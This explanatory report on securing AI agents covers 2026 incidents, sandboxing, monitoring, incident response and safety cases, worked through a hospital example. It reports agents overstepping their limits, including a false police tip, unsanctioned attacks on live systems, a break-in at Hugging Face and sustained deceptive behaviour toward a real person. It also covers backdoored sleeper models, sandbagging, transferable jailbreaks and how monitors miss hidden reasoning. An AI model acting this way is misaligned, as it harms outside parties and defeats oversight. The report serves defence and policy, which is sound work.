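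One of the models was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far less capable than Mythos. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Making a false witness statement requires no skill at finding security flaws. The failed assumption was that a model with web access would use it only for its task. A stronger sandbox would not have helped while that access remained open. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during the testing phase of training. American officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

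### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

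The agents did not try to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so the barrier held. But it protected only AISI. The safety of people outside depended on AISI's assumption that agents would use the internet only to fetch tools. Relying on that assumption had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often either model would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long sequence by a single Mythos agent, and later agents reused things that earlier ones had left online. AISI had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe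 it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, but agents sometimes went beyond that scope even with correct instructions.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the main sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

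The actions began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, from a general security system not designed to monitor agents. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of that alert. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also building finer controls on network access, requiring staff to justify that access for each evaluation, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

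### Astra's opposite results in two tests

OpenAI's test with decoy targets suggested that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to cross a boundary. But in a later simulated test by AISI, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches a target through software that the target relies on.

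| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | An attempt to reach decoy security systems near the task | A completed supply-chain attack on targets outside the task |
| Safeguards | Not blocking anything | Cybersecurity classifiers switched off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The tests counted different things, which probably explains part of the difference. AISI's test counted completed attacks, which take skill, so Astra could score higher than Sol even if both tried equally often. OpenAI's test counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. Neither test had active cybersecurity safeguards, so their absence doesn't explain the difference.

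The two tests also gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI built its test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, and it had already used lessons from that incident to strengthen Astra's safeguards and training. Astra may have learned to respect boundaries like those in the decoy test without applying the same caution to a software supplier. OpenAI also tested Astra on office work in which an automatic reviewer had refused one of its actions, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. But a refusal is a clear signal, and an agent may receive no such signal when it does something outside its task.

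The strength of the evidence from a score of zero also depends on the number of trials. If a model makes no attempts in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a service that ran 10,000 similar tasks might see about 300 attempts.

Neither result is an estimate of what Astra does in normal use. AISI's result matters more for designing a sandbox, because if a model often leaves its task in even one realistic setting, the design can't rely on the model's restraint. The hospital should expect fewer attempts to get past the barrier from a well-trained model, but should still build the barrier on the assumption that the model will try.

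### Guidance for test environments

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) advised isolating agents before most of these incidents were public. On 24 July, ASD (2026) recommended strict controls on interactions between systems. In August, ASD listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make unsafe actions more likely.

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, which followed on 12 November, is more specific. It is for organisations that test a model's cybersecurity abilities or try it out in their defences, especially if the model can run code or use networks, or has reduced safeguards. It tells them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. It also recommends narrow, short-lived credentials and tests of emergency shutdown procedures.

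ASD also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The July incidents support this. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, which was false, and AISI's prompt did not tell the models to avoid involving real people. Both organisations think clearer instructions might have helped, and such instructions take almost no effort to write. But they work only if the model follows them, so the hospital should also block the connections that its instructions forbid.

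The guidance does not cover production environments. The hospital could use it while trying out its agent on the test copy, but would need other controls before connecting the agent to anything on the wards.

### Monitoring that halts a task

OpenAI now monitors every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It monitors all use of Astra with tools. As in OpenAI's checks for misuse, fast classifiers pass anything suspicious to slower systems, which here examine the model's actions and written reasoning. This is one possible version of the detector whose design Guillotine does not specify.

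The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The whole process could take an hour, during which an agent making one tool call every ten seconds would make 360 calls, more than enough to do damage. An hour would still have been fast enough at Hugging Face if the monitors really would have given more than a day's warning. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases.

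Astra's public version already has a faster response, because its monitoring can stop a task automatically. A person using ChatGPT may then have to review the action before the model continues. If another company's software is using the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power for a safeguard. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, though this varies widely. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips running monitored agents would need about 2,000 more. But monitoring requires no new type of processor, and OpenAI already uses it.

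A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best when the model writes down what it is about to do, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident openly did. Mickens and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Monitors should therefore also check actions and network traffic, which a model cannot hide by leaving them out of its written reasoning.

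### Practising the shutdown and the restart

The hospital also can't assume that its stop button works until staff have tested it. In a drill, they could give the agent a harmless job, order a stop halfway through, and then check whether its credentials still work, whether any of its jobs are still running, including on other machines, and whether it has left files that another agent could use. They should repeat the drill with the agent's own controls disabled, since in a real emergency they might have to cut the connection from outside.

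The decision to restart matters just as much. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July once it had repaired the package service, but the people in charge did not yet understand how agents had been using it. OpenAI has since begun setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Guillotine's requirement of five votes to loosen isolation has the same purpose, but five people who lack the relevant facts can still approve a bad restart.

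An organisation that can work without an agent will also find it easier to shut one down. ASD gives similar advice to operators of water, energy and other vital services. iTnews' *ASD to critical infra* reports that these operators should be able to run essential services for three months while fully disconnected from the internet and other systems. They would reduce their connections in stages, much as Guillotine does, and disconnect completely only as a last resort. To meet such a long target, they have to find out which systems they depend on, because a business can survive without its billing system for a week much more easily than for three months.

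The hospital could ask the same question about its agent. Its five analysts will hesitate to suspend the agent over an alarm that is probably false if they have stopped checking for flaws themselves. If they still do some of the checking by hand, they can leave the agent off until someone has read the logs.

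## Which routine cybersecurity practices work for AI, and which need changing?

Before the hospital rented an agent, its security staff already kept a list of its machines, installed patches, stored logs and rehearsed for break-ins. Much of this work carries over because most of an AI system is ordinary software. The model causes the difficulty, because it may respond differently to the same request and nobody can repair it by correcting a line of code.

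### How three projects choose controls for AI

American government agencies generally pick their security controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists more than 1,000 controls in 20 families, such as access control, personnel security and incident response. NIST wrote them for information systems in general, and several groups have since tried to work out how to apply such controls to AI.

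Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, considered nuclear power as a model for AI safety but preferred cybersecurity. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, and operators can shut one down to reach a safe state. Software changes much faster, and its defenders face attackers who keep looking for new weak points. Ee and colleagues recommend three approaches, which give different reasons for adopting a control:

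- **Functional.** The developer lists the outcomes it must achieve, such as identifying risks and acting on them, and adopts controls that help achieve them. This can protect against threats nobody has seen before, but it's hard to tell which activities matter most.
- **Lifecycle.** The developer goes through design, training, release and operation, and asks what each stage needs. This catches problems early, but can miss work that belongs to no single stage, such as guarding against disloyal staff.
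- **Threat-based.** The developer lists the methods that attackers use or could use, and adopts controls that stop them. This leaves out accidents.

Ee and colleagues would use all three approaches, starting with the functional one because it has the most detailed guidance. They applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, and found gaps in review before release, monitoring after release and incident response. Monitoring was still a weakness three years later, at the time of the Hugging Face break-in.

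They also wanted someone to write a catalogue like SP 800-53 for AI. SAFE-AI, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, reuses SP 800-53 itself. It starts from ATLAS, MITRE's database of attacks on AI systems, and divides a system into four elements: the surrounding infrastructure, the software platform, the model and the training data. A control applies if it addresses a threat to one of these elements. The guidance for a control can differ between elements. For example, an integrity check might mean verifying a signature for the platform but looking for planted examples in the training data. SAFE-AI changes only three of the seven steps in the US government's risk-management process, so assessors can keep most of their routine.

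NIST is writing "overlays", which adjust a standard set of controls to a particular kind of system. According to a January outline (NIST, 2026), it matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, assumes that the organisation already has the standard set for a moderate-impact system, and then tailors the controls to the use case. Least privilege is already in the standard set, so NIST only explains that it also covers AI agents and training pipelines. The overlay also adds a control against data exfiltration, which the standard set lacks.

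The assumption of moderate impact suits many office tools, but not a model that writes exploits. NIST reserves "high" for systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. The outline invites comments on this assumption. A hospital with a high-risk tool should probably start from the stricter set of controls.

The overlays are also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to mid-2026. The page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the January outline as the newest overlay document, so the hospital can use the method but doesn't yet have a finished list to follow. (An executive order in September told American agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.) The outline covers predictive AI, such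 as a program that screens job applications. Agents come last in the planned series, which NIST hopes to finish in 2027. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft of a new attack taxonomy that focuses on agents, so NIST may have to revise the mapping before the agent overlay appears.

MITRE and NIST both start mainly from attacks on AI systems, which makes it easy to overlook harm without an attacker, though MITRE acknowledges that accidents need attention too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, addresses this gap by covering incidents in which the AI system is the source rather than the target.

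### Inventory and configuration

An inventory lists an organization's machines and programs, and a configuration baseline records their approved settings. When a supplier announces a flaw, staff use the inventory to find the affected machines. They also investigate any machine that no longer matches its baseline. This works if the records cover everything that affects how a system behaves.

For an AI system, the records have to cover more. NIST adds machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings, and warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. An agent's behaviour can also depend heavily on its configuration. OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The hospital should therefore treat its agent's instructions as part of the configuration,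 keep every version and require approval for changes. It should also ask the developer for a fixed model version, or at least for notice of updates, because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same.

The inventory also has to include the agent's access. Saul (2026), who heads the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers with security incidents, advises organisations to list an AI system's service accounts, keys and tokens and map where its data go. He wants this done before an incident, because staff cannot quickly revoke a key they don't know exists.

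Software teams usually try a program in a test environment before moving it to the better-protected live one. MITRE points out that a model trained on sensitive data may later reveal that data, so staff have to protect the model as carefully as the data. If the hospital trained a model on patient records, it could not safely copy that model back to an ordinary test machine. This problem doesn't arise if the model only reads the records and its weights don't change, although the records may still end up in logs.

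### Where the model came from

Before installing a program, a careful buyer checks the supplier's digital signature and asks for a list of components. The signature shows that nobody altered the program after the supplier signed it, and the list shows whether the program contains a library with a known flaw. Neither helps if someone tampered with the program inside the supplier's own systems. According to Ee and colleagues, attackers did this to SolarWinds and used its update process to infect 18,000 companies. Investigators could at least find the malicious code in the update, and other companies could then scan for it.

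Digital signatures work as well on model weights as on other files, and buyers can list and scan the libraries around a model as usual. But nobody can read the weights to check for a planted behaviour. MITRE observes that vendors do not describe their training data well, and that most organisations will run other people's models with little or no way to determine the risks.

In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 could have found nothing wrong, and the model's signature would have been valid. Buyers therefore cannot rely on provenance checks and a round of tests alone, and also need to limit what the model can do. The researchers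 planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common such models are.

### Vetting staff and vetting models

Employers check the backgrounds of people before giving them sensitive access, and remove that access when those people leave. Both practices work for AI essentially unchanged. People who can copy a model's weights, edit the code that serves it or switch off its safeguards need the same checks as administrators of other critical systems.

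Some companies now give agents work they would once have given only to vetted staff, but there is no background check for a model. The nearest equivalent is testing it before use, but good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Astra, for instance, did well in OpenAI's decoy test and badly in the AI Security Institute's. Vetted staff also have a reason to behave because they could lose their careers or liberty, and that risk may not deter a model.

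Copies of a model are also more alike than employees. Suppose one clerk in 1,000 is dishonest. A company with 500 clerks has about a 40% chance of employing at least one dishonest clerk, and the other clerks may notice what he does. If the company instead uses 500 copies of a model with a dangerous tendency, every copy has that tendency. They won't necessarily all act on it, and some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But copies are poor checks on each other. A new version of the model also needs new tests, much as a new employee needs a background check.

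### What a log can explain

Ordinary software logs events such as logins, connections and commands. An investigator can compare these logs with the program's code to see why it acted as it did, and can often reproduce a fault by giving the program the same input.

An agent's log may show that it read a supplier's note and then asked to send a file to an outside address. That makes prompt injection likely, but investigators cannot confirm it by inspecting the model's weights as they could by reading a program's code. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports their concern that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injections and changes in a model's behaviour. They also wanted systems to record the model's reasoning, which would help, though a model's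 written reasoning is not always accurate.

After its July incident, the AI Security Institute knew what its agent had done online but not when the agent had understood its actions were real.

Reproducing an incident is also harder with a model than with conventional software. If an agent strays from its task in one run out of 50, investigators would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it stray again, even if they recreated the conditions exactly. They also need the same model. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise organisations to preserve the weights and the surrounding environment as evidence. A hospital that rents its model cannot preserve the weights itself, so its contract should require the developer to do so.

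Gaps in the records can make the response to an incident worse. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that operators who cannot see how far a problem extends may suspend far more of a system than they need to. But fuller logs create a privacy problem, because prompts and tool results often contain sensitive information. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the workshop did not resolve this conflict. If the hospital's agent reads an error message containing patients' names, the log becomes another store of patient data. The hospital would need to restrict who can read the log and decide how long to keep it.

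### Patching and retraining

To fix a flaw in the hospital's record system, a programmer changes the faulty lines and then runs regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. Patches sometimes break things, but programmers can see what they changed and work out which other functions depend on it.

Scanning for known flaws and patching them still works for the software around a model. NIST suggests scanning AI systems at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at regular intervals. The hospital may have to patch all its software faster, though, because models like Astra are very good at turning known flaws into working exploits. Staff who are afraid to update the infusion pumps can't delay as long once a flaw becomes public.

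Retraining a model is less precise than patching software. It adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and nobody can list every behaviour that might change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It began withdrawing the update within days.

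A larger set of tests would have caught this problem, and OpenAI could add a test for flattery afterwards. But tests cover only behaviours that someone has thought to check. Developers can compensate by releasing an update to a few users first and keeping the old version ready. Some fixes don't require changing the model. If the hospital's agent tries to run exploits on the live record system, staff can add a rule to the tool broker that blocks the action immediately, and they can test that rule like any other code. Waiting for the developer to retrain the model would take longer and give a weaker guarantee.

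### Reporting flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software normally tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing the details. Customers then learn from the publication which fix to install. This practice depends on a maker who can fix the flaw, usually in a particular product.

Flaws in a model's safety training often do not fit the usual pattern of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it once it is fixed. In 2023, researchers showed that a program could automatically generate text that got past the safeguards of several companies' models. They developed the attack on open models and found that it often worked on closed ones too. They told the companies before publishing, but no complete fix existed. The companies could block the published examples, but the same method could produce more.

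Developers and researchers can still share findings about how AI models can be attacked or misused, but they have to be more careful about who sees the details. Ee and colleagues recommend building databases of these attacks and misuses, and strongly considering limits on public access. Researchers could give developers a working attack while publishing only the type of weakness and how well the known defences work. However, smaller developers and the hospitals that use their models may then not learn that they are exposed.

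Developers also have to notify others when their models harm someone. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set up a channel for reports from outsiders, contact affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. A developer that only waited for complaints would have missed at least two of the intrusions that Anthropic found in July.

Even in ordinary software, AI finds so many flaws that it puts pressure on the system for reporting and fixing them. Ee and colleagues put the number of newly disclosed flaws in common software at about 20,000 a year in 2023. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found more than half that number in about two months. The rules for reporting flaws need not change, but the people who confirm and fix them, some of them volunteers, may not keep up.

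### Incident response and rollback

Incident response usually has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment and recovery; and a review afterwards. In a typical case, staff disconnect an infected computer, remove the intruder's software and restore the files from a backup. In a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026), Saul considers these phases proven but argues that organisations need to rethink each of them for models and agents.

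Classifying the incident is harder. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that exceed its operator's limits, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. An agent that obeys a planted instruction falls outside the definition. The distinction is useful in a final report, but it depends on the cause, which responders often don't know at first. If the hospital's agent starts scanning a clinic's network, staff should stop it the same way whatever the cause, and classify the incident after reading the records.

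Containment has to cover everything the agent is authorized to access. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and services. Staff also have to revoke the agent's credentials, and Saul's list of keys helps them do that. Participants also warned that agents may do damage faster than people can respond, so the hospital needs to decide in advance which events should automatically suspend the agent.

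The Vanguard USA reports that, before an agent restarts, the agencies want operators to confirm that monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk. These checks alone would not have been enough before OpenAI's restart in early July, because someone also had to ask how the agents had used the package service.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. A developer that has kept a model's old weights can roll the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The hospital would also have to restore the old instructions and clear the agent's memory, where a planted instruction could otherwise survive.

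Restoring a model does not reverse what it has done. At the AI Security Institute, later agents reused material that earlier ones had left online. Starting each run with a fresh agent did not prevent this, because the material was on other people's systems. Ordinary software has the same limit, since rolling it back cannot recall an email it has sent. But its designers usually know what kinds of action it can take and can plan how to reverse each one, while an agent with a command line may do something nobody planned for.

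The hospital therefore needs a record of everything the agent changed outside its own environment, and a separate remedy for each change. Staff can restore altered records from a backup and follow a mistaken email with a correction. They can't recall a leaked network plan, but they can change the network until the plan is out of date.

### Whether AI is just another application

Some organisations are mainly extending their existing security controls to AI. The Center for Internet Security has published guides that apply its widely used list of controls to AI models and agents. Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* reports that teams can use the guides to secure these systems without adopting a new framework. Similarly, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile adds AI priorities to NIST's general cybersecurity framework, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft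 Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

The incidents of 2026 strongly support this view. OpenAI's sandbox had a connection it didn't need, and Anthropic's test machines were on the internet without Anthropic knowing. An accurate inventory and a strict list of permitted connections would have dealt with both problems, and neither requires a theory of how models think. Hospitals also have staff and auditors who understand the existing controls, and a new framework would take years to reach them.

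The opposing view is that the old controls relied on systems behaving predictably, which AI models don't always do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) concludes that traditional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply it to AI, according to MeriTalk. The report lists updating NIST's incident-response guidelines among the areas for future work, though MeriTalk notes that the plans have no deadlines. MITRE keeps most of the assessment process but warns that assessors used to ordinary systems may overlook threats specific to AI.

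The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because it concerns different controls. Operators can write a list of permitted connections without predicting what the model will try, but to write a regression test they have to guess which behaviours might change. Controls like the list still need more care than before, because NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. An agent might find within a day a mistake in the list that would have gone unnoticed for years in an ordinary system.

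| Practice | Unchanged | Adapted | No working equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and configuration | Lists of machines, software and connections | Records of instructions, model versions, data sources and agents' keys | Predicting from the settings how a change will affect the model |
| Provenance | Signatures, lists of software components | Records of training data, tests of behaviour | Inspecting weights for planted behaviour |
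| Staff vetting | Checks on people with sensitive access | Tests of each new model version | A background check on a model |
| Logging | Records of logins and connections | Records of prompts, tool calls and reasoning, preserved weights | A reliable record of why the model acted |
| Patching | Fixes to the software around the model | Retraining with broad tests and gradual release | Correcting one fault and knowing what else changed |
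| Disclosure | Private reports of ordinary software flaws | Restricted sharing of attacks, notice to people a model has harmed | Waiting for a complete fix to a flaw in safety training |
| Incident response | Assigned roles, drills, backups | Automatic suspension, revoked credentials, checks before restart | Reproducing an agent's behaviour on demand |
| Rollback | Restoring software and data | Restoring an earlier model and clearing its memory | Undoing every action an agent might take |

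Most entries in the last column reflect the current state of research and could change. If researchers learned to find the part of a network that causes a particular behaviour, alter it and show that nothing else had changed, developers could patch a model much as they patch a program. Rollback would remain limited however well researchers understood the model, because it cannot recall a file that the model has already sent.

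## How can anyone tell whether the safeguards are good enough?

A hospital could adapt all its routine security practices to AI and still not know whether its safeguards are good enough. Engineers in other fields have several ways to judge this, but they developed many of them for hazards that do not react to defences.

### Four kinds of proof

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that American nuclear regulators require a reactor's designer to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Nobody can watch a reactor for that long, so engineers list the ways an accident could unfold and combine the failure rates of the parts involved. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, they fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, provided that no single fault disables both.

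This works because pumps break by accident and at fairly steady rates. An attacker who wants both pumps off will look for the cable that powers both, and once he finds it, the calculated rate no longer applies. Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones, because a new exploit can change the odds within a day. Failure probabilities are still useful for accidental failures in an AI system, such as how often the hospital's log server stops working.

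In a penetration test, an organisation asks people to attack its own system. The test can reveal real flaws, but if the testers fail to get in, the organisation learns only that they could not do it in the time they had. The result also goes out of date, because next month's model may find a flaw that this month's missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the company's strongest models now attack its training sandboxes continuously, so the attackers improve as the models do. However, if a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, the sandbox would look stronger than it is.

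To certify a system, an inspector checks it against a published list of requirements. A certificate shows that the owner met them at the time of the inspection, but attackers can read the list too, and the inspection may be poor. In their RAND study of American security rules, Mitch and colleagues cite research on the scanners used to check companies that handle payment cards. Some scanners did not reliably detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes got certificates.

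A safety case can use all three as evidence, but its author has to explain why together they show that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The author also has to say which attackers the argument covers and when it stops being valid. Reviewers can then see what the author assumed about an adaptive attacker, though they still can't predict what the attacker will do.

### The arithmetic of layers

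Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by adding others. Suppose a service has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently:

*share of attacks that get through = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1%*

One attack in 1,000 succeeds. Now suppose that 2% of attacks defeat all three safeguards through a weakness they share. At least 20 attacks in 1,000 get through, which is twenty times as many. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 8.2% of the remaining attacks:

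*2% + 98% × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%*

Almost all the successful attacks now use the shared weakness. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal it, because each would miss 10% of attacks with or without it. Testers have to send attacks through all three together. If the shared weakness lets 2% of attacks through, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 150 such attacks would succeed. To support the claim that only 0.1% get through, testers would need to see about 3,000 attacks all fail, and those attacks would have to resemble the ones a real attacker would choose.

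The calculation also helps a developer decide what to add. A fourth safeguard that misses 10% of attacks and has the same weakness would lower the total only from 2.05% to 2.00%. One that misses half of all attacks, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 1%.

These percentages apply to a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker who finds the shared weakness will use it every time and may tell others, so attacks that made up 2% of the test could make up half of all attacks next month.

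Safeguards built from similar models are likely to share weaknesses. Suppose a developer uses one base model to answer requests, classify them and review suspicious accounts. All three versions learned from much the same text, so a disguised harmful request that gets past one may get past the others. If the developer also trained them on the same examples of attacks, they will tend to fail against the same kinds of attack. Even models from different companies can share weaknesses. In 2023, researchers found that attacks developed on open models often worked on closed ones.

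Monitors can also depend on the same evidence. If a model's written reasoning omits its intention to cheat, a second monitor that reads the same reasoning will add little. A tool broker with a fixed list of permitted addresses fails for other reasons, such as a bug or a forgotten rule, so pairing a monitor with a broker is better than pairing it with another monitor.

During training, when OpenAI is less sure that a model will behave as intended, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once people use the model for practical work, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. This is hard to avoid, because an agent needs access to outside systems to be useful. But it means that when the agent can do the most damage, OpenAI depends most on the model's training and on the models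 that monitor it, and these may well share weaknesses.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of the older design rules argued that they did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*), so a company could follow every rule and still build something dangerous.

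Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The scope is the system the case covers and how people will use it. The objectives are the criteria for what counts as safe enough, the arguments are the reasons the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and then a board or regulator decides. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until they find the case convincing.

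Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for an assistant that anyone can use with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. Experts set red lines for dangerous abilities, and tests show that the model is below them, with a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

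OpenAI could not use this argument for Astra's cybersecurity abilities, because it has already classified them as Critical. It would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. Both claims are harder to demonstrate, since they depend on how attackers and the model behave.

Wasil and colleagues' proposal for "affirmative safety" puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that they stay below acceptable levels of risk set by regulators. One illustrative limit is a one in 100,000 chance that a model's offensive cybersecurity abilities lead to a major national security risk. They don't say what period this limit covers. It would be far stricter per century than per day, but no developer could currently show that it meets either standard.

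In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed that developers make the case for a model's safety with evidence about its outputs, its internal workings and its training. Evidence about its workings matters because a deceptive model might give the same answers as an honest one. They suggest a test in which developers receive perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and must pick out the deceptive ones using only cases in which all the models behave identically. Success would be much better evidence against deception than more good answers from the model. However, they found that research into the circuits inside models had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen the case for a model's safety.

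Critics of safety cases say they give false assurance because good ones are very difficult to write and to review properly. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Safety cases for AI are newer, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan call the debate about them "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They are from the University of York, where researchers study safety in established industries as well as AI.

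### A safety case for the hospital

Suppose the hospital wants to use its agent for a year. The case covers one version of the model, five analysts and the test copy of the record system. The objective is that the agent's work will neither interrupt patient care nor give an outsider a working exploit.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach any machine used for patient care | A separate network with no link to the wards, a map of every connection, attempts to break out | Someone adds a link, or the map omits one |
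| A planted instruction cannot make the agent send out hospital data | Review of the broker's code, tests with hostile documents | A permitted address belongs to a supplier whose account an attacker controls |
| Exploits stay in the restricted store (weakest step) | Background checks, approval by a colleague, a record of every download | An analyst with a valid reason to open an exploit copies and sells it |
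| Staff can stop the agent before it does serious damage | Timed drills with the agent's own controls disabled | The agent does the damage before anyone raises an alarm |

The claim about patient care shows why a case needs an argument as well as test results. The five analysts give the agent 100 tasks a day, or about 25,000 in a working year. If testers ran 300 similar tasks and saw no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 250 escapes a year. To support a rate below one a year by testing alone, they would need about 75,000 runs without an escape. The lack of a cable between the two networks is much better evidence, because it does not depend on what the model tried in the tests.

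The claim about exploits is the weakest because no test can show whether an analyst will later want to take one, and the download record helps only after someone has. The hospital could strengthen the claim by letting the system run exploits on the test copy, showing analysts only the result and the faulty code, and deleting each exploit once the supplier has fixed the flaw. Analysts could then no longer take a finished exploit, though a skilled analyst could still write one from the faulty code.

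The hospital would have to review the case whenever the developer changed the model or someone added a connection. It also needs a reviewer who does not want the project to go ahead. Its security team has probably spent months on the agent, and people in that position are good at finding reasons a gap doesn't matter.

### OpenAI's cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea much earlier in development. OpenAI now thinks developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. That summer's incidents support this timing. Agents, including a prototype not yet available to customers, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a safety case required only for release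 would have come too late.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants the process to work:

1. The training team writes the case. It also checks for faulty tasks that would let the model earn a high score by cheating, and keeps records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
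2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and makes its own estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.
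5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissent report is probably the best part of this design, because it gives someone the job of disagreeing. The automatic pause is also sensible, since it works even if the person on duty doesn't respond. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. OpenAI would open the case to its internal oversight bodies, give auditors enough access to check it, and make senior leaders personally responsible for it in their performance reviews.

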